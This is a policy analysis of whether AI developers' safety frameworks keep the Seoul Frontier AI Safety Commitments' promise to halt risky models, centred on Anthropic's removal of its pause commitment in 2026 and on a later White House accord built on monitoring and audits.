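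A company's practice can be weaker or stronger than its written framework suggests. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had put its safeguards for high biological and chemical risk into use with ChatGPT Agent, launched on 17 July 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar step by Anthropic that May, when it turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In both cases a framework led to action on a particular model, which scores based only on a framework's wording cannot measure.

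Companies' own ratings are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. In the 2026 survey, Google said its framework was fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta said theirs were substantially implemented, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. Yet OpenAI scored higher than Google and Meta in the institute's assessment of safety frameworks that year. Companies with vague frameworks can finish implementing them sooner than companies with demanding ones, which may always have more to do.

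The scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's scores are based on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and METR lists five later versions. Meta and xAI have replaced the documents that the study assessed.

### How much the pledge caused

The Commitments could have prompted at most eight of the frameworks: those of Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came before the Commitments and inspired them. Magic also published its policy before it signed.

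The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments did prompt most of the frameworks. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, and xAI released a draft that month. These companies differ in size, country and business, and their models were not all reaching the same stage at the time. The obvious thing they shared was the Seoul deadline. Without it, some might still have written a framework eventually, as the practice was already spreading among leading developers, but six companies would have been unlikely to do so within weeks of one another.

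Naver published its framework after the summit but months before the deadline, so it may have been responding to the pledge or to the same pressures that led it to sign.

All twelve companies on METR's list signed the commitments, while large developers that did not sign, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, had published no framework. This fits the idea that signing made a difference. But the companies most willing to publish a framework were probably also the most willing to sign, so the comparison exaggerates the pledge's effect. It also leaves out the eight signatories that published nothing suitable, which shows that signing was evidently not enough to make a reluctant company publish.

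It is hard to see any benefit from signing among the companies that did not publish a framework. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, a signatory, a D- for safety frameworks, the same grade as Alibaba's cloud division, which has not signed the Commitments. Mistral, also a signatory, received an F, as did DeepSeek, which has not signed. The institute attributed Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative.

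The frameworks that the pledge may have prompted are also less detailed than the ones it copied. They scored about 16% on average in the study by Stelling and colleagues, compared with 29% for those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Motive doesn't explain all of this difference, because these three companies had more experience with frontier models and had already revised their frameworks. Still, the difference suggests that a deadline is more likely to get a company to publish a framework than to make it detailed. A company could do better without being a leading developer, since G42 scored 24% with outside help.

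Since 2025, legislation has given companies a separate reason to publish. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The European code of practice, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models that do not sign it must show compliance with the EU's AI Act in another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the Californian law took effect. Five American developers issued fuller frameworks in the following months, which the Future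 of Life Institute linked to the approaching legal deadlines. The Seoul pledge may have contributed indirectly to all three sets of rules, because voluntary frameworks informed them, though lawmakers could also have drawn on earlier frameworks. A new framework from a large American developer in 2026 is weak evidence that the company is keeping its Seoul promise, because Californian law would require one anyway.

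## Whether companies still promise to halt

Commitment IV's promise to halt has no exception for competitors' actions. Four of the leading American signatories have added such an exception to their safety frameworks, some more openly than others. Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that four leading companies had weakened or voided such pledges.

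### What the frameworks promise

| Company | Document | Terms for halting | Do competitors matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Delays development and deployment in two defined situations; otherwise would "strongly consider" pausing | Yes, both situations depend on them |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Halts further development of a "Critical" model until it has defined adequate safeguards; releases a "High" model only with sufficient safeguards | Yes, it may relax its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |
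| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 2026 | An internal body decides whether a model that has reached a critical level can go ahead | Yes, in judging how much risk a release would add |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 (replaced April 2026) | Stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and mitigations cannot prevent it | Yes, through the word "uniquely" |
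| Naver | AI Safety Framework, 2024 | Withholds some special-purpose systems; deploys others only once safeguards have proved effective | Not in the passages METR quotes |

OpenAI's wording is the closest to the Seoul text, but it includes an exception that Commitment IV does not. If another developer releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

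The company came close to applying its rule in August 2026, when it restricted internal work on Astra but did not stop all work on the model. Commitment IV allows this if the restrictions kept the risk below the threshold, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

Google DeepMind makes allowance for rivals with weaker safeguards, so a Google model could pass because another company had been careless, without any change to the model itself.

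Meta's 2025 framework plainly committed the company to stop, but only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, that commitment would not apply. The framework has since been replaced, so Meta's row in the table shows the original terms.

Naver's terms for halting cover only deployment, so they would not require the company to stop if it trained a dangerous system and kept it in-house. G42's framework, the other non-American one with such terms, covered both development and deployment when METR compared the documents in December 2025.

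### Anthropic's earlier commitment

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Under this policy, the company would pause if a model was about to reach the next safety level before the safeguards were ready. The policy was very close to Commitment IV.

Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or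 was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

Anthropic agreed to the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, between those two versions, when its policy's exception covered little more than emergencies. The policy therefore began to move away from the Seoul text five months after the summit, well before the better-known change in 2026.

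Anthropic also explained the earlier change less clearly. Its October 2024 changelog describes the update as "maintaining" the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and does not list the wider exception among the notable changes. Williams and Freund write that many people still believed the pause commitment was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

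Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason, given in the introduction, is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on all developers, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

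A second reason for dropping the pause concerns honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund report this argument and take it seriously. It applies equally to every Seoul signatory, because each company judges its own models. But it is at least as strong an argument for having someone outside the company make that judgement as it is for dropping the pause.

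Anthropic also argued that some safeguards were out of reach. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, claims that no one can currently reach the highest level on RAND's security scale. The company also said it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. Of Anthropic's reasons, these are the most closely connected with the state of the science, but they have an obvious weakness as a defence under Commitment IV, because the company promised to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards.

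Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. The change affects more capable models. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They add that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

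The policy replaces the pause with a requirement that Anthropic explain its decisions. Each Risk Report must state how much risk remains after mitigations and whether the benefits of the company's models justify it. Anthropic may also make a "marginal" argument that its models add relatively little to the risk other developers' models already pose. If that argument is a major part of a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. When industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

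Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution to those risks is small. The company could therefore publish a finding that a model's risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Such a report would be the best evidence outsiders could realistically get of a breach of the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic had little reason to write one under its old policy.

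### The appendix on competitors

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). The appendix covers three situations, and the last row of the table shows what applies in all others.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
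| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor is level or close behind and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific | It "would strongly consider pausing" |

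A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model that could substitute for scarce weapons experts but not automate research would trigger neither promise to delay, although the company has a separate threshold for such a model.

The evidence the appendix calls for will also be hard to obtain. Anthropic warns that it often will not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead should be rare. The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and some of the strongest Chinese developers have never published a framework. The situation in the last row, where Anthropic promises least, is therefore the most likely of the four.

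These terms may soon apply. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. The estimate covers a narrower set of abilities than Anthropic's threshold, which refers to a doubling of overall progress, but it concerns the same kind of change.

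Four updates followed version 3.0, and none restored the earlier commitment. The most relevant, version 3.1 of 2 April, clarified that Anthropic might consider pausing even where the appendix did not require it. The company described the April changes as mostly clarifications. This one does little to help anyone check compliance, since a company can strongly consider pausing and then decide against it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which could at least expose a poor decision to go ahead.

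### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

News outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had stopped. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delay to the model's release, and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. ABC News reported the delay to training and its dates. The difference matters because Commitment IV covers development as well as deployment.

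The delay was a substantial step by a company with close rivals, but Anthropic was not acting on its promise to halt. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused the delay, and presented it as a way to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic did not announce that the model's risks would exceed a threshold. The episode weakens the claim that a company cannot afford to slow down alone. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) linked the rise to the announcement. But Anthropic had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long halt would cost.

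In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the same sentence he wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a kind of promise to halt, but it depends on a general belief about AI, whereas Commitment IV depends on whether a company can control the risks of a particular model.

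He also proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to Commitment IV, except that the government would enforce it on everyone. Anthropic therefore still appears to support the Seoul rule for the industry, but no longer appears willing to follow it alone. Its October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

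### The case that Anthropic fell short of Commitment IV

Anthropic now promises to delay only if its competitors are behind or are careful themselves. Commitment IV contains no such condition, so on a plain reading Anthropic has made an unconditional promise conditional.

Anthropic could answer that its recommendations for the industry are not its thresholds in the Seoul sense, so falling short of them breaks no commitment. But Commitment II requires each company to set thresholds, and Anthropic's policy has no other limits that could serve as them.

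The gap is also narrower than some critics imply. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for two of its four main thresholds, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It makes no such prediction for new kinds of these weapons, and for automated research it writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI. Those two thresholds concern its most capable future models, for which a promise to halt would be most useful.

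Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped the commitment, because the old promise meant that doing so would do more damage to its reputation. They think a pause would have credibly signalled that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to solve the collective action problem. In their view, a Risk Report that reaches the same conclusion while justifying deployment will not have the same effect. They also fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency in return.

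By late November, former supporters of Anthropic were criticizing it. Nolan described the AI safety community as a group Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally.

### The case for the defence

Anthropic published its change and the reasons for it in February 2026, as the revision clause requires. That may be enough if the clause is read broadly, but not if it is read narrowly, as letting a company change its methods but not its promise to halt.

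Anthropic's doubts about tests and safeguards fit the clause's reference to evolving science, but its main argument, about competitors, does not. AI developers were already competing intensely in May 2024, when the companies accepted a text with no exception for competition.

The better argument for the change is that a company that stops alone could make other companies' models more dangerous, even though it removes its own contribution to the danger. Suppose a careful company's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and two careless rivals' models have a 5 in 1,000 chance each. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls from about 11 in 1,000 to about 10 in 1,000. It rises above 11 only if the rivals' models each become more than a tenth more dangerous, perhaps because nobody is producing safety research for them to copy or pressing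 them to improve.

If the leading company stopped, rivals might instead slow down because it was no longer pushing them. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either effect. The collective action argument shows that stopping alone *might* fail to reduce the total risk, but the company has not shown that it would fail.

The first Outcome of the Seoul text covers how companies manage the risks of their own models, not the risk from the industry as a whole, so even a convincing argument about total risk would not settle whether a company had kept its promise. A company that concluded the promise did more harm than good could tell the two governments and ask them to change the text. Anthropic's changelog does not mention the Seoul pledge, and the company is still on the list of signatories.

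Williams and Freund defend the change mainly as the most honest of three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would have made it fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Instead, it dropped the commitment, explained why and offered more transparency. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, so they believed less was lost than other critics did.

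Their view became more favourable the longer they studied the policy, largely because of the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only the company's staff use. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest further promises that would not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They wrote this in March 2026, and Amodei's proposals for legislation in November partly answer that last point.

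The defence is persuasive about candour but weaker about compliance. A company does less damage by openly withdrawing a promise than by secretly intending to break it, but others may have relied on the promise in the meantime. The two governments announced it publicly, and the public had no reason to think it depended on the behaviour of companies that had never signed.

The narrow reading of the revision clause makes better sense of the document, and under that reading Anthropic's current policy does not meet Commitment IV. When the company cannot control a model's risks, its procedures no longer lead to a halt except in rare situations. Anthropic may not have broken its promise to halt, however, because no public evidence shows that it has developed or deployed a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds.

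Other companies have similar problems. OpenAI, for example, could not use the Seoul text to justify releasing a model under its exception that its normal rules would block. But OpenAI still has a general rule that leads to a halt, with a limited exception, while Anthropic has only a limited promise to delay.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House accord that six Seoul signatories joined on 29 September 2026 is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Seoul text has no signatures, but President Donald Trump signed this accord, as did Amodei, Jensen Huang for NVIDIA, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

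The document sets out "four layers of controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) described in detail:

- Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
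- An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as their models improve.

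The four layers do not include a promise to halt. They set no threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, and they never require a company to stop developing a model or keep it from the public. The closest commitment is the duty to fix problems. A company might have to suspend a model to fix it, but the commitment leaves that choice to the company and does not specify what should happen if a problem cannot be fixed.

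In other respects the Joint Commitment goes further than the Seoul text. It calls for monitoring during training, which Commitment I requires only "as appropriate". It also requires an outside auditor, whereas Commitment VIII lets a company explain that no outsiders are involved. But the auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended. A company could pass such an audit with a model whose residual risk was above the company's own threshold, as long as its monitoring had detected this.

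The two pledges would work well together. An auditor under the Joint Commitment could check whether a company had followed Commitment IV, which outsiders usually can't do because they don't know the residual risk. But none of the four layers requires that check, and the auditor would have nothing to check if a company's framework no longer led to a halt.

The Joint Commitment has no more legal force than the Seoul pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When Trump listed agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public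 about their own conduct.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start". The signed text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. A law limited to those steps would require companies to monitor and audit their models but would not require them to stop.
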